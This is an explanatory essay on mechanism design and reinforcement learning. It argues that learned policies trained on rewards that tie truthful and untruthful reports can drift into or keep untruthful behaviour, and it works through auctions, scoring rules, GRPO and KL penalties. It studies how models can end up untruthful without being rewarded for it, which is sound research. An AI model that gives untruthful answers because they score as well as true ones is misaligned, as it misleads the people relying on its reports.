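# Why weak incentive compatibility may fail when the incentivized agent is a learned policy

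## Truthful mechanisms, weak and strict incentives, and learned policies

Mechanism design is the part of economics that studies how to write rules for agents who have private information and pursue their own interests. An auctioneer does not know what the bidders are willing to pay, and someone who buys forecasts does not know what the forecasters really believe. The usual aim is a rule under which each agent does best by telling the truth. Many well-known rules meet a slightly weaker standard, under which the truth is never worse than a lie but some lies do equally well. Economists often accept this because they assume that an agent with nothing to gain from lying will not lie. That assumption is much less safe for a computer program that learned its behaviour by training on rewards. If a lie and the truth earn the same reward, the reward does not steer the program towards the truth.

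### Weak and strict incentive compatibility

A mechanism is a rule that turns agents' reports into outcomes and payments or rewards. A report is whatever the agent submits, such as a bid or a forecast. *Secure implementation* (Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato, 2007) represents a mechanism as a function from the agents' strategies to a set of possible outcomes. In a direct mechanism, each agent's strategy is a claim about its own preferences, and one of the available claims is the truthful one. *Mechanism Design Basics* (Goldner, 2023) defines a dominant strategy as one that maximizes the agent's payoff regardless of what the others do.

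Write Uᵥ(r, x) for the payoff of an agent whose true value is v, who reports r while the others report x. The two versions of incentive compatibility are then:

| Weak | Strict |
|---|---|
| Uᵥ(v, x) ≥ Uᵥ(r, x) for every v, r and x | Uᵥ(v, x) > Uᵥ(r, x) for every v and x, and every r other than v |

*Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) gives both inequalities for auctions. It also defines the margin, which distinguishes the two, as the smallest amount an agent loses by departing from the truth, taken over all values, all false reports and all reports by others. A strictly incentive-compatible mechanism with finitely many possible reports has a positive margin. The margin is zero if there is a tie anywhere, meaning a situation in which two or more strategies earn the same expected reward.

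### The second-price auction

The second-price auction is the standard example of a truthful mechanism. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The winner's payoff is its value minus the price, and the losers' is zero.

Garg's *Networks and Markets* gives the usual argument for bidding one's true value. Let B be the highest rival bid. A bidder whose value is below B would have to overpay to win, so it prefers to lose, and a truthful bid loses. A bidder whose value is above B profits from winning, and a truthful bid wins. The bid determines whether the bidder wins but not the price it pays if it does, so no other bid can do better than the truthful one, though many can do equally well.

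Suppose two bidders have values 1 and 0.5. The table covers the lower-value bidder, first when the rival bids 1 (truthfully) and then when the rival bids 0.3.

| Lower bidder's bid | Its payoff, rival bids 1 | Price the winner pays, rival bids 1 | Its payoff, rival bids 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 (truthful) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1.1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |

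Against the rival who bids 1, every losing bid earns the lower bidder the same as the truthful bid. The higher bidder is also indifferent among winning bids, because any bid above the lower bidder's 0.5 wins the item at a price of 0.5. Truthful bidding by both is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player gains by deviating alone, but it is not a strict equilibrium, in which any player who deviated alone would lose by it.

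In the last column, where the rival bids 0.3, a bid of 0.2 forgoes the profit that the truthful bid earns. Every false bid earns less than the truthful bid against some rival bid. If the rival's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, bidding r instead of v reduces profit by (r − v)²/2 on average. For a bidder with value 0.5 who bids 0.4, the average loss is only 0.005.

### Two ways of scoring a forecaster

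Forecasting is an even simpler case because it needs only one agent. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening, and she is paid 1 if her forecast is on the correct side of one half and nothing otherwise. Any report above one half then earns 1 exactly when the event happens, so reports of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.99 all have an expected payment of 0.7.

The Brier score uses squared error instead. It charges a penalty of (p − y)², where p is the report and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For a forecaster whose belief is q, the expected penalty is

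q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the penalty for misreporting, which equals (p − 0.7)² when her belief is 0.7. The second term depends only on how uncertain the event is, so her report doesn't affect it.

| Report | Expected payment, one-half rule | Expected Brier penalty | Penalty added by misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
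| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.7 | 0.2941 | 0.0841 |

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a scoring rule as proper if no report has a lower expected penalty than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. The one-half rule is proper when its payment is counted as a negative penalty, and the Brier score is strictly proper. Glenn Brier introduced his score in 1950 because he wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game.

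The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, assigns a loss of −log of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Misreporting raises the forecaster's expected loss by the KL divergence between belief and report, a measure common in machine learning. This is the average, weighted by the believed probabilities, of the logarithm of each outcome's believed probability divided by its reported probability. It is zero only when the belief and report are the same. With natural logarithms and a belief of 0.7, reporting 0.6 adds about 0.02 to the expected loss, and reporting 0.99 adds about 0.78.

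### The assumption about indifferent agents

The standard assumption in economic theory is that agents break ties in the designer's favour. In contract theory, for example, a principal pays an agent according to results because she cannot observe his effort. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) assumes by default that an agent who is indifferent between several actions picks the one the principal likes best, and calls this the canonical tie-breaking rule.

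In their running example, the principal's payoff depends on how the agent breaks a tie. The possible results are worth 0, 1 and 7 to the principal. The agent can do nothing, at no cost, and produce the worthless result. Moderate effort costs him 1 and gives even odds of the results worth 1 and 7. High effort costs him 2 and raises the odds of the best result to five in six. The optimal contract pays him 3 if the best result occurs and nothing otherwise. Moderate effort then brings him 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and high effort brings him 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. He is exactly indifferent, but the principal nets 3.5 from high effort and 2.5 from moderate effort.

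A principal who wants to pay as little as possible cuts the payment until the agent is indifferent between the intended action and an alternative. The theoretically optimal contract is therefore often the one that depends most on how the agent breaks ties.

The usual defence is that a tiny change to the contract would remove the tie. Raising the payment from 3 to 3.03 makes high effort better than moderate effort by 0.01, at an extra cost to the principal of 0.025. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (2024) assumes favourable tie-breaking for its main analysis, but also proves a version of this defence for agents who make a sequence of decisions. If the process never returns to an earlier state and the principal has a single favourite among the tied policies, an additional bonus of any size above zero can make that favourite the agent's only optimum. Other papers state the assumption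 without further discussion, as *Engagement Maximization* (2022) does for an internet user who is indifferent about when to stop reading.

This is a good argument about an agent who responds to any advantage, however slight, because the mechanism with the tie is then the limit of mechanisms without one, and studying the limit loses little. It is a weaker argument about actual people. Saijo and colleagues cite laboratory experiments, including second-price auctions, in which very few subjects revealed their true valuations although doing so was a dominant strategy.

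### When a free lie is expensive for someone else

The contract example and the auction share the essential feature that the agent's payoff is the same for both tied options, but the principal's is not. When the lower bidder in the auction reduces its bid from 0.5 to 0, its payoff stays at zero and the seller's revenue falls from 0.5 to zero.

Efficiency can suffer as well as revenue. Saijo and colleagues map the Nash equilibria of the two-bidder second-price auction and find a region in which the bidder with the lower value wins. Suppose the bidders value the item at 1 and 0.5, and the low-value bidder bids 1.2 while the high-value bidder bids 0. The low-value bidder gets the item for free and can't do better. The high-value bidder could win only by paying 1.2 for something worth 1 to her, so she can't gain by changing her bid either.

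The missing property is called non-bossiness. A mechanism is non-bossy if no agent can change the outcome without changing its own payoff. Ties are then harmless, because reports that give an agent the same payoff also lead to the same outcome. In one of the paper's examples, a mechanism divides a cake among agents who value it differently, and money changes hands. An agent who gets no cake can slightly misstate his value and still get no cake and the same money, so truth-telling is not strictly better for him. But with suitably designed payments, his misstatement changes nothing for anyone else either, so the designer still gets the intended result.

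When a forecaster misreports, the harm falls on whoever uses the forecast. Under the one-half rule, a forecaster who believes the chance of success is 0.7 loses nothing by reporting 0.99, but a person who then skips insurance, thinking the chance of failure is 1% rather than 30%, may lose a lot.

### What a learned policy is

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of choosing each available action in a given situation. In a learned policy, these probabilities depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, which are set by training on rewards rather than by hand.

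The simplest form is the softmax policy. Each action has a score, and its probability is the exponential of that score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. In an example from *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), scores of 3.0, −1.0 and 0.1 become probabilities of 0.932, 0.017 and 0.051.

Policy-gradient training changes such a policy by trial. The policy samples an action, the environment returns a reward, and the training algorithm shifts the parameters so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) splits the update into two factors:

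change in parameters ∝ (reward − baseline) × (the direction that makes the sampled action more likely).

The baseline is a reference reward, often the average of recent rewards, that is subtracted from each new reward. A reward above the baseline makes the action more probable, a reward below it makes the action less probable, and a reward equal to it changes nothing. If the baseline does not depend on the action, subtracting it does not change the average update but makes individual updates less noisy. In a softmax policy, the score of an action sampled with probability π changes in proportion to (reward − baseline) × (1 − π), and the other actions' scores move in the opposite direction in proportion to their own probabilities.

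Suppose this learner is the lower bidder and chooses between bids of 0, 0.25 and 0.5. It starts with the three scores above, so it bids 0 in 93.2% of rounds and bids truthfully in 5.1%. The rival always bids 1, so the learner always loses and its reward is always 0. With a baseline of 0, every update is also 0, and after a million rounds the policy still bids truthfully 5.1% of the time.

The policy in this run is optimal at every step, since no policy could earn more against that rival. The economist's tie-breaking rule is an extra assumption about which optimal policy the agent chooses, and the update formula has no term that corresponds to it. A designer who wants the agent to be truthful when lying would earn the same has to use the rewards, the starting policy or the training method to make that happen. The reward does not push towards lying either, so if the policy had started out truthful,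 these updates would have left it truthful.

When several behaviours earn the same reward, other influences in training can affect which one a policy learns. Developers who train language models often add a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the current policy and a reference model, which favours tied behaviours close to that model. Training methods also have implicit biases, meaning they tend to reach some solutions rather than others that meet the objective equally well. The talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* gives an example from image classification in which colour and shape predict the label equally well during training. When the colours are swapped after training, the model classifies by colour. Neither influence has a built-in connection with truth.

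No-regret learners are a second family, which matters wherever several agents adapt to one another. Regret is how much more the best single fixed action would have earned in hindsight than the learner did. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever the other players do. This requirement is fairly weak. For example, a bidder with value 0.5 who bids 0 in every round against a rival who always bids 1 has no regret, because no fixed bid would have earned more.

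Multiplicative weights is a standard no-regret method. It makes each action's probability proportional to exp(η × the total reward that action would have earned so far), where the learning rate η sets how strongly the method responds to rewards. If two actions would always have earned the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays at its starting value.

### Three situations that look alike

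In all of the examples so far, an agent can be untruthful and lose little or nothing, but further training would help more in some than in others.

Under the one-half rule, a forecaster who believes 0.7 gets the same payment for reporting 0.99 as for reporting 0.7, whatever anyone else does and whatever happens in the world. More data therefore cannot separate the two reports. Saijo and colleagues prove that, in a direct mechanism where truth-telling is dominant, every dominant strategy leads to the intended outcome if and only if the mechanism satisfies weak non-bossiness. This condition requires that any change of report that can alter the outcome also alters the agent's own payoff against at least some reports by the others. If a mechanism fails this condition, some agent can change its report in a way that can alter the outcome but never its own payoff, however varied its opponents are.

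In a second-price auction, underbidding ties with truthful bidding only against some behaviour of the other bidders, so what a learner learns depends on which behaviour it meets. If each bidder's value changes from round to round, the lower bidder sometimes faces rival bids just below its own value, and it forgoes profit by underbidding. *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (2020) finds that a broad class of no-regret learners converges to truthful bids under those conditions. When the values are fixed at 1 and 0.5, the lower bidder soon loses every round. In that setting, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, measured an average price of about 0.27, where truthful bidding would give 0.5. The tie arises partly because the other learner has stopped making the low bids that would give the lower bidder a reason to bid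 its full value.

Incentives for forecasts about alternative actions can have the same structure. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) studies a decision-maker who asks several forecasters what would follow from each possible action, takes one action, and scores only the forecasts about that one. Honesty about the other actions is weakly incentivized. A large enough lie about an action that would otherwise not be taken can still hurt the forecaster who tells it, because another forecaster may gain by getting that action chosen.

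In the third situation, the truth is strictly better than lying, but by too small a margin to be learned in the time available. Suppose the truth earns γ more per round than some lie, and a multiplicative-weights learner with learning rate η starts with equal weights on both. After T rounds, the truth is exp(ηγT) times as likely as the lie. A common choice of η is 1/√T, which makes the ratio exp(γ√T). With γ = 0.001 and 10,000 rounds, the ratio is about 1.1, so the learner lies almost as often as it tells the truth. With 100 million rounds, it is about 22,000. Aggarwal and colleagues use a general guarantee with a similar threshold, under which learners reliably abandon an action only once its total reward trails another action's by more than a set fraction of T.

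Those figures are for a learner that receives, after every round, the reward each action would have earned. A policy-gradient learner receives only a noisy reward for the action it sampled. If rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, an average over 250,000 samples has a standard error of 0.001, which is as large as the margin.

Strict propriety doesn't prevent this problem, because small misreports may barely change the expected score. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes 0.70 and reports 0.69 loses only 0.0001 in expectation. Adding an arbitrarily small bonus, as contract theorists do, has the same limitation. Such a bonus is enough for an agent that notices every advantage, but a learner needs one large enough to detect given the noise and the number of training rounds.

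## How a policy drifts among equally rewarded actions during training

The bidder that always lost kept the same policy for a million rounds because its reward was always zero. If every action earns 1 instead, the incentives are the same, but the policy changes because, without a baseline, each update reinforces whichever action the policy sampled. Over many updates, chance alone can turn a mostly truthful policy into a mostly untruthful one.

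### A tie between two actions

Suppose a softmax policy chooses between a truthful and an untruthful action, each with a reward of 1, and is trained without a baseline. Let p be the probability of the truthful action and η the learning rate. The calculation is easiest using the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which equal the truthful action's score minus the untruthful action's score. They are zero at p = 0.5 and positive when the truthful action is more likely.

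With probability p, the policy samples the truthful action. The update then adds η(1 − p) to that action's score and subtracts the same amount from the other's, so the log-odds rise by 2η(1 − p). With probability 1 − p, the policy samples the untruthful action, and the log-odds fall by 2ηp. The average change is

p × 2η(1 − p) − (1 − p) × 2ηp = 0,

and its variance is

p × [2η(1 − p)]² + (1 − p) × [2ηp]² = 4η²p(1 − p).

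With η = 0.1 and p = 0.5, each update moves the log-odds up or down by 0.1. The variances of successive updates add, so after 100 updates the standard deviation of the log-odds is about 0.1 × √100 = 1. A change of that size takes p from 0.5 to about 0.73 or 0.27.

On average, each update moves the policy less as it approaches either extreme. The table shows this for η = 0.1. The last column gives the approximate average number of updates before a policy that starts with probability 0.5 on each action first gives either action the probability in that row. The approximation treats the small steps as continuous motion, which gives (L²/2 + cosh L − 1)/η² updates to reach log-odds of L or −L.

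| p | Change after a truthful sample | Change after an untruthful sample | Standard deviation of one update | Average updates to get there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | +0.02 | −0.18 | 0.06 | 600 |
| 0.99 | +0.002 | −0.198 | 0.02 | 5,900 |
| 0.999 | +0.0002 | −0.1998 | 0.006 | 52,000 |

At p = 0.99, the policy samples the untruthful action about once in 100 updates. The 99 small rises and the single large fall cancel out, so the policy hardly moves. In *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) prove more generally that the average squared size of an update is at most a constant times 1 − π, where π is the probability of the most likely action.

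The policy therefore spends more and more of its time with nearly all its probability on a single action. The average change in the log-odds is zero everywhere, so updates do not favor this state on average, but the policy is slow to leave it.

A policy that starts out mostly truthful can still become untruthful. Because the average change in log-odds is zero, a policy that starts with log-odds x of being truthful reaches L before −L with probability of about (x + L)/2L. If it starts out 90% truthful, it has about a 74% chance of becoming 99% truthful before it becomes 99% untruthful, and about a 26% chance of the reverse.

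### Whether the policy settles on one action

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) states a stronger result for a bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses among actions, called arms, and receives the chosen arm's reward. The bandit has K good arms with reward 1 and one bad arm with reward 0. The theorem covers REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method described above, and GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method for language models that samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It states that under either method, with a small enough learning rate and no KL penalty, the probability of a single good arm is certain to converge to 1.

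The first half of the proof shows that the policy stops choosing the bad arm. The second half compares the leading good arm with a rival. Let u be the amount by which one update changes the leader's score minus the rival's. The update multiplies the ratio of the rival's probability to the leader's by e^(−u), so the proof requires the average of e^(−u) to be below 1. Lemma C.6 instead shows that the average of e^u is above 1, which does not imply that the average of e^(−u) is below 1. For example, if u is +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, both averages are about 1.005.

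The bad arm does push the policy towards the leader. If the leader has probability p₁, the rival p₂ and the bad arm q, an average REINFORCE update raises the leader's score relative to the rival's by ηq(p₁ − p₂). But this push fades as the policy learns to avoid the bad arm. With η = 0.1 and probabilities of 0.72, 0.24 and 0.04, the leader's score gains only about 0.002 on the rival's on average. The average ratio of the rival's probability to the leader's still rises by 0.18%, whereas the lemma requires it to fall.

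Without a bad arm, REINFORCE never settles. The log-odds of two tied arms are a martingale, a process whose expected next value is its current value, and no step is larger than 2η. By a standard theorem, a martingale with bounded steps either converges to a finite value or swings without limit in both directions. The log-odds cannot converge, because their steps do not shrink to zero at any finite value, so the policy crosses even odds infinitely often.

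When the log-odds start well above zero, the average wait for them to return to zero or below is infinite. If it were finite, their expected value when they return would equal their starting value, which is impossible because they start above zero and end at or below it. In a training run of any fixed length, a long stay near one arm can therefore look exactly like a permanent collapse.

It is still an open question whether the fading push from a bad arm is enough to make one tied arm win permanently when updates are sampled. Mei and colleagues show that it is enough when the learner uses the exact average update at every step, provided the tied arms did not start exactly equal. The leading arm then pulls further ahead of its tied rival without limit. They expect the argument to extend to sampled updates, but their convergence theorem assumes that no two arms have the same average reward.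 *Small steps no more* (2025) keeps this assumption and lists removing it as an open question. Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, also assume that there are no ties when they prove convergence for any constant learning rate.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives a sound but weaker result. Once a policy has stopped making mistakes, no further update reduces, in expectation, its distance from an even split among the correct moves, measured by KL divergence. With two actions, this distance is log cosh(x/2), where x is the log-odds. This function curves upwards, so random movement in x raises its average. Individual runs can still swing back and forth.

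### What freezes a tie and what moves it

Subtracting the right baseline from the reward stops the drift. If both actions earn 1 and the baseline is exactly 1, updates don't change the policy. A policy that was untruthful 60% of the time when the baseline became exact will stay that way.

GRPO similarly doesn't update the policy when rewards are tied. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If every answer in the group earned the same reward, all the differences are zero, and the version that Dang and colleagues analyse skips the update. So if every answer the policy gives, truthful or untruthful, earns a reward of 1, GRPO never changes the policy.

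The table compares these cases for the two-action policy.

| Training condition | Variance of one change in the log-odds |
|---|---|
| Both rewards are 1, no baseline | 4η²p(1 − p) |
| Both rewards are 1, baseline b | (1 − b)² × 4η²p(1 − p) |
| Rewards average 1 with standard deviation σ, baseline exactly 1 | σ² × 4η²p(1 − p) |
| GRPO, every answer earns 1 | 0 |

The baseline is usually an estimate, and the policy drifts while the estimate is wrong. With a fixed baseline of 0.9, each step is a tenth of the size it would be without a baseline, and a spread of 1 in the log-odds takes about 10,000 updates instead of 100. If the baseline improves during training, the policy drifts early and then almost stops. For example, if the baseline starts at 0 and closes 1% of its remaining gap to the reward after each update, then with η = 0.1 and an even start, the log-odds drift by about 0.7 in total.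 The policy ends up roughly 67% or 33% truthful.

When actions have the same average reward, noise in the rewards keeps moving the policy even if the baseline is exact. A human rater might give the same answer different scores on different days, and training will then reinforce whichever action happened to receive the higher scores. Jia and Ouyang describe policy-gradient training with a learned baseline as continuous motion with two parts, one driven by differences in average reward and one by reward noise. In a tie, the first part is zero and only the noise moves the policy. If the standard deviation of the reward is 0.5 and η = 0.1, the log-odds take about 400 updates to spread by 1.

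Wrong answers also let a policy drift between equally rewarded types of answer, because they make the rewards within a group unequal. Suppose a GRPO group contains five correct answers of type A, two correct answers of type B and one wrong answer. The average reward is 0.875, so each correct answer gets a normalized advantage of about +0.38 and the wrong answer gets about −2.65. In a simple softmax policy with one score per type, the advantages total 1.89 for type A and 0.76 for type B. After division by the group size of eight, A's score rises by about 0.14η more than B's, where η is the learning rate, although both types earned the same reward. The more common type usually appears more often in a group, so its score rises more on average.

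Updates for other inputs can also change how a policy chooses between tied actions, since a neural network uses the same parameters for many inputs. For example, in *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes*, Charniak (2020) trained agents to walk to a goal on a small grid and described each position from the agent's point of view. An agent that learned not to walk into a wall from one square also learned something about every other square with a wall on the same side. Similarly, an update on a prompt where two answers earn different rewards can change the policy on a prompt where two answers tie. If many such updates push in the same direction, the policy's drift on the tied prompt is no longer random.

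Q-learning treats ties differently. It estimates the future reward of each action and prefers actions with higher estimates. Wang and colleagues prove that, with rewards for each step and enough exploration, Q-learning gives all valid next moves the same estimate in the long run. A policy that chooses by softmax over those estimates then gives the tied moves equal probability, so random differences between their probabilities fade instead of accumulating.

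### Small margins and large learning rates

Making the truth slightly better does not remove the problem at once. Suppose the truthful action earns 1 and the untruthful action 1 − Δ, again without a baseline. The log-odds now rise by 2ηΔp(1 − p) on average, while the variance is still close to 4η²p(1 − p). From even odds, the chance of reaching −L before L is approximately

1/(1 + exp(ΔL/η)).

With Δ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the policy becomes 99% untruthful before it becomes 99% truthful in about 39% of runs. Lowering the learning rate η to 0.01 reduces this to about 1% of runs because it shrinks the random movement more than the average movement, although training takes longer.

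Jia and Ouyang's theorem guarantees that the policy eventually converges to the better action at any constant learning rate, but it doesn't bound how long this takes. Their bound on the total reward lost along the way requires a learning rate below a threshold, which with two actions is the margin divided by the larger of the two reward variances. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) constructs a harder case with more actions, in which the lost reward grows linearly with time unless the learning rate is at most of order Δ².

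### Loss of diversity in language-model training

The best evidence of drift in practice comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker gives a language model's answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. A problem often has several correct solutions, which tie at a reward of 1. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that any policy that produces only correct answers maximizes this objective, whether it uses one solution or spreads its probability over all of them. The experiments therefore test whether training preserves variety among tied solutions. They don't compare truthful with untruthful answers, but the update treats any two equally rewarded answers the same way.

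*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) measures this variety as an effective number of solution types, defined as e raised to the entropy of the types among correct answers. Two equally common types count as 2, while a split of 99% to 1% counts as about 1.06. The measure excludes wrong answers, so a policy does not score as less diverse just because it makes fewer mistakes.

In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) isolated the effect of sampling with a small simulation. Their policy chose among 300 responses. Two groups of 20 responses were correct and started with equal probability, while the other 260 responses were wrong and together started with about 4% of the probability. The researchers trained the policy with a GRPO-style update on 8, 16 or 32 samples at a time and ran each setting 50 times.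 The probabilities of the two correct groups diverged in every setting, generally more with fewer samples, but stayed equal in the limit of infinitely many samples.

The same researchers then checked whether a disappearing solution type comes back. They called a type under-sampled when the policy would produce it less than once per batch on average. In 832 of 900 runs, one type became under-sampled within 1,000 updates, even though training included a small KL penalty. Only 2.6% of those types recovered in the next 200 updates. Many of these runs began with unequal groups, so chance was not the only cause. A window of 200 updates cannot distinguish a permanent loss from a long absence, but the effect is the same if the developer stops training at that point.

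Wang and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to find paths through a graph of 100 nodes, and found a similar loss of variety. Valid paths earned 1 and invalid paths 0, with no baseline. The variety of the model's paths kept falling after it reached 100% accuracy on its training problems. In the end it produced only one path for each pair of start and end points, and its accuracy on new problems also declined. This matches the two-action calculation, in which a policy without a baseline drifts even when it makes no mistakes.

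Charniak had already measured uneven choices between equally good moves. He recorded the difference between the two moves' probabilities, which would average 0.5 if every possible split were equally likely. The measured averages were between 0.70 and 0.81. Adding a training term that rewarded more varied choices reduced them to between 0.54 and 0.67. Adding estimates of each position's value to the policy-gradient method did not solve the problem. The estimates were correctly almost equal for the two moves, so they did not push the policy back toward an even split.

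In full-scale language models, researchers often use a less direct measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that repeats the same approach gains less from extra attempts. Li and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters by GRPO and tested it on six sets of mathematics problems. Average pass@1 rose from 20.9% to 24.8%, while pass@8 rose only from 44.2% to 45.4%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, pass@1 rose from 46.9% to 52.7% and pass@8 fell from 77.6% to 75.5%. These results are consistent with a loss of variety, but they don't isolate drift among correct solutions, because pass@k also depends on which problems the model can solve at all.

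The same caution applies to Dang and colleagues' finding that pass@k for larger k could fall during reinforcement learning while pass@1 improved. Their direct measurements of variety, such as the share of distinct sequences of arithmetic steps, came from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example solutions and has no tied rewards.

Limited sampling can also favour solutions that were common from the start. Gai, Zeng and colleagues prove in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) that a correct solution is more likely to gain probability if the original model already produced it often. A solution can earn a reward only when it appears in the training samples, so training rewards common solutions more often than rare ones, even when both would earn the same reward. In 16 samples, a solution with a probability of 20% appears at least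 once 97% of the time, and one with a probability of 1% only 15% of the time.

One remedy is to store solutions before the model stops producing them. Li and colleagues collected varied correct answers from the original model and trained on them again whenever the current model had become less likely to produce them. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, this raised average pass@8 to 46.9%, with pass@1 at 24.9%. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) proposes a related method that keeps one verified example of each solution type and trains on all the types equally. A developer who wanted to protect truthful answers this way would first have to know which of the equally rewarded answers were truthful.

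## What decides between tied strategies when the reward does not

Random drift can lead two otherwise identical training runs to different strategies that earn the same reward. A training method can also have an implicit bias towards some equally good solutions, which pushes every run in the same direction. A model with only two weights can show how this happens.

Suppose the model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and a correct answer of 1. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fit perfectly. Gradient descent on the squared error always changes w₂ by twice as much as w₁, because x₂ is twice as large. If the weights start at (0, 0), they therefore end at (0.2, 0.4), the closest perfect solution to the start. If they start at (1, 0), they stay there because they already fit the example.

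The two solutions disagree on new inputs. If x₂ changes sign, making the input (1, −2), the first predicts −0.6 and the second still predicts 1. Both have zero training error, so the starting weights and which feature was larger in training determined which solution training reached. In much larger models, the starting policy and the features also decide between tied strategies.

### Staying close to the starting policy

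Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that policy-gradient training with a reward of 0 or 1 ends at the optimal policy nearest to the starting policy. In their theorem, this is the policy π with the smallest KL(π‖π₀) among those that the model can represent and that always earn 1, where π₀ is the starting policy and the divergence is weighted by π's probabilities.

The proof treats training as two alternating steps. The first step removes from the current policy every answer that earns 0 and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. The resulting distribution has the lowest KL divergence from the current policy of any distribution that contains only rewarded answers. The second step fits the model to that distribution as closely as possible.

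Suppose a policy initially gives a truthful answer 32% of the time, an untruthful answer that earns the same reward 8% of the time, and an answer that earns nothing 60% of the time. Discarding the unrewarded answers leaves 80% truthful and 20% untruthful, the same four-to-one ratio as before.

| Final policy | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|
| 80% truthful, 20% untruthful | 0.92 |
| Always truthful | 1.14 |
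| Always untruthful | 2.53 |

The theorem assumes a finite set of answers and a family of policies that forms an exponential family, as simple softmax policies do. The paper acknowledges that neural networks generally don't meet this condition. The detailed version also assumes that every policy in the family gives every answer some probability, and that some policy in the family is never wrong. Taken literally, these two assumptions conflict whenever a wrong answer exists, so the result only makes sense for the limit that training approaches.

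A more serious gap is in the fitting step. The paper shows that a policy-gradient update is one gradient step towards the rescaled distribution. However, its convergence result requires the fit to be exact in every round, or the errors to have a finite sum across rounds, whereas ordinary training takes one small step and then samples again from the changed policy.

Average softmax updates raise the ratio of the more common rewarded answer to the less common one as long as some answers go unrewarded. If s is an answer's score and the steps are very small, e^(−s) for the untruthful answer minus e^(−s) for the truthful one stays constant, which makes the whole path easy to calculate. In the example, the truthful share of rewarded answers rises from 80% to 92% by the time unrewarded answers have fallen to 10%, and to 97% when they reach 1%. If the starting probabilities of the truthful and untruthful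 answers had been swapped, the truthful share would have fallen from 20% to 3% by the same point.

So exact projections preserve the starting ratio, exact average gradients exaggerate it, and sampling adds the random drift. To different degrees, they all favour whatever the policy was already doing rather than the truth as such.

### What a KL penalty preserves

A KL penalty, which subtracts β times the divergence from the reward, gives a firmer hold on the starting policy. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, use the standard formula for the policy that is then optimal:

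π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two answers with the same reward have their starting probabilities multiplied by the same factor, so the ratio between them cannot change. Dang and colleagues prove that REINFORCE with a KL penalty keeps this ratio too, provided that training converges. For the same starting policy as before, the formula gives:

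| β | Truthful | Untruthful, same reward | Unrewarded | Truthful share of rewarded answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.6% | 12.9% | 35.6% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 77.9% | 19.5% | 2.7% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 0.007% | 80% |

A weaker penalty removes more of the unrewarded answers but doesn't change the balance between the tied ones, so a policy that starts out 80% or 20% truthful stays at that percentage.

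The penalty also makes a bad starting policy harder to correct. If the truthful answer earns Δ more reward than the untruthful one, its odds grow by a factor of exp(Δ/β). With β = 0.05, a margin of 0.01 moves a policy from 20% truthful to only 23%. Reaching 99% takes a margin of about 0.30.

With sampled updates, the policy doesn't settle exactly because each sample still moves it, but the penalty now pulls it back. For two tied actions that both earn 1, trained without a baseline, the log-odds fluctuate around their starting value with a standard deviation of about √(η/β) when this value is small. With a learning rate η of 0.001 and β = 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.14, which keeps a policy that starts 80% truthful mostly between 78% and 82%. With η = 0.1, the same penalty is too weak to keep the policy near 80%. This is consistent with the simulation by Li and colleagues, in which solution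 types faded out despite a small KL penalty.

### Evidence from trained models

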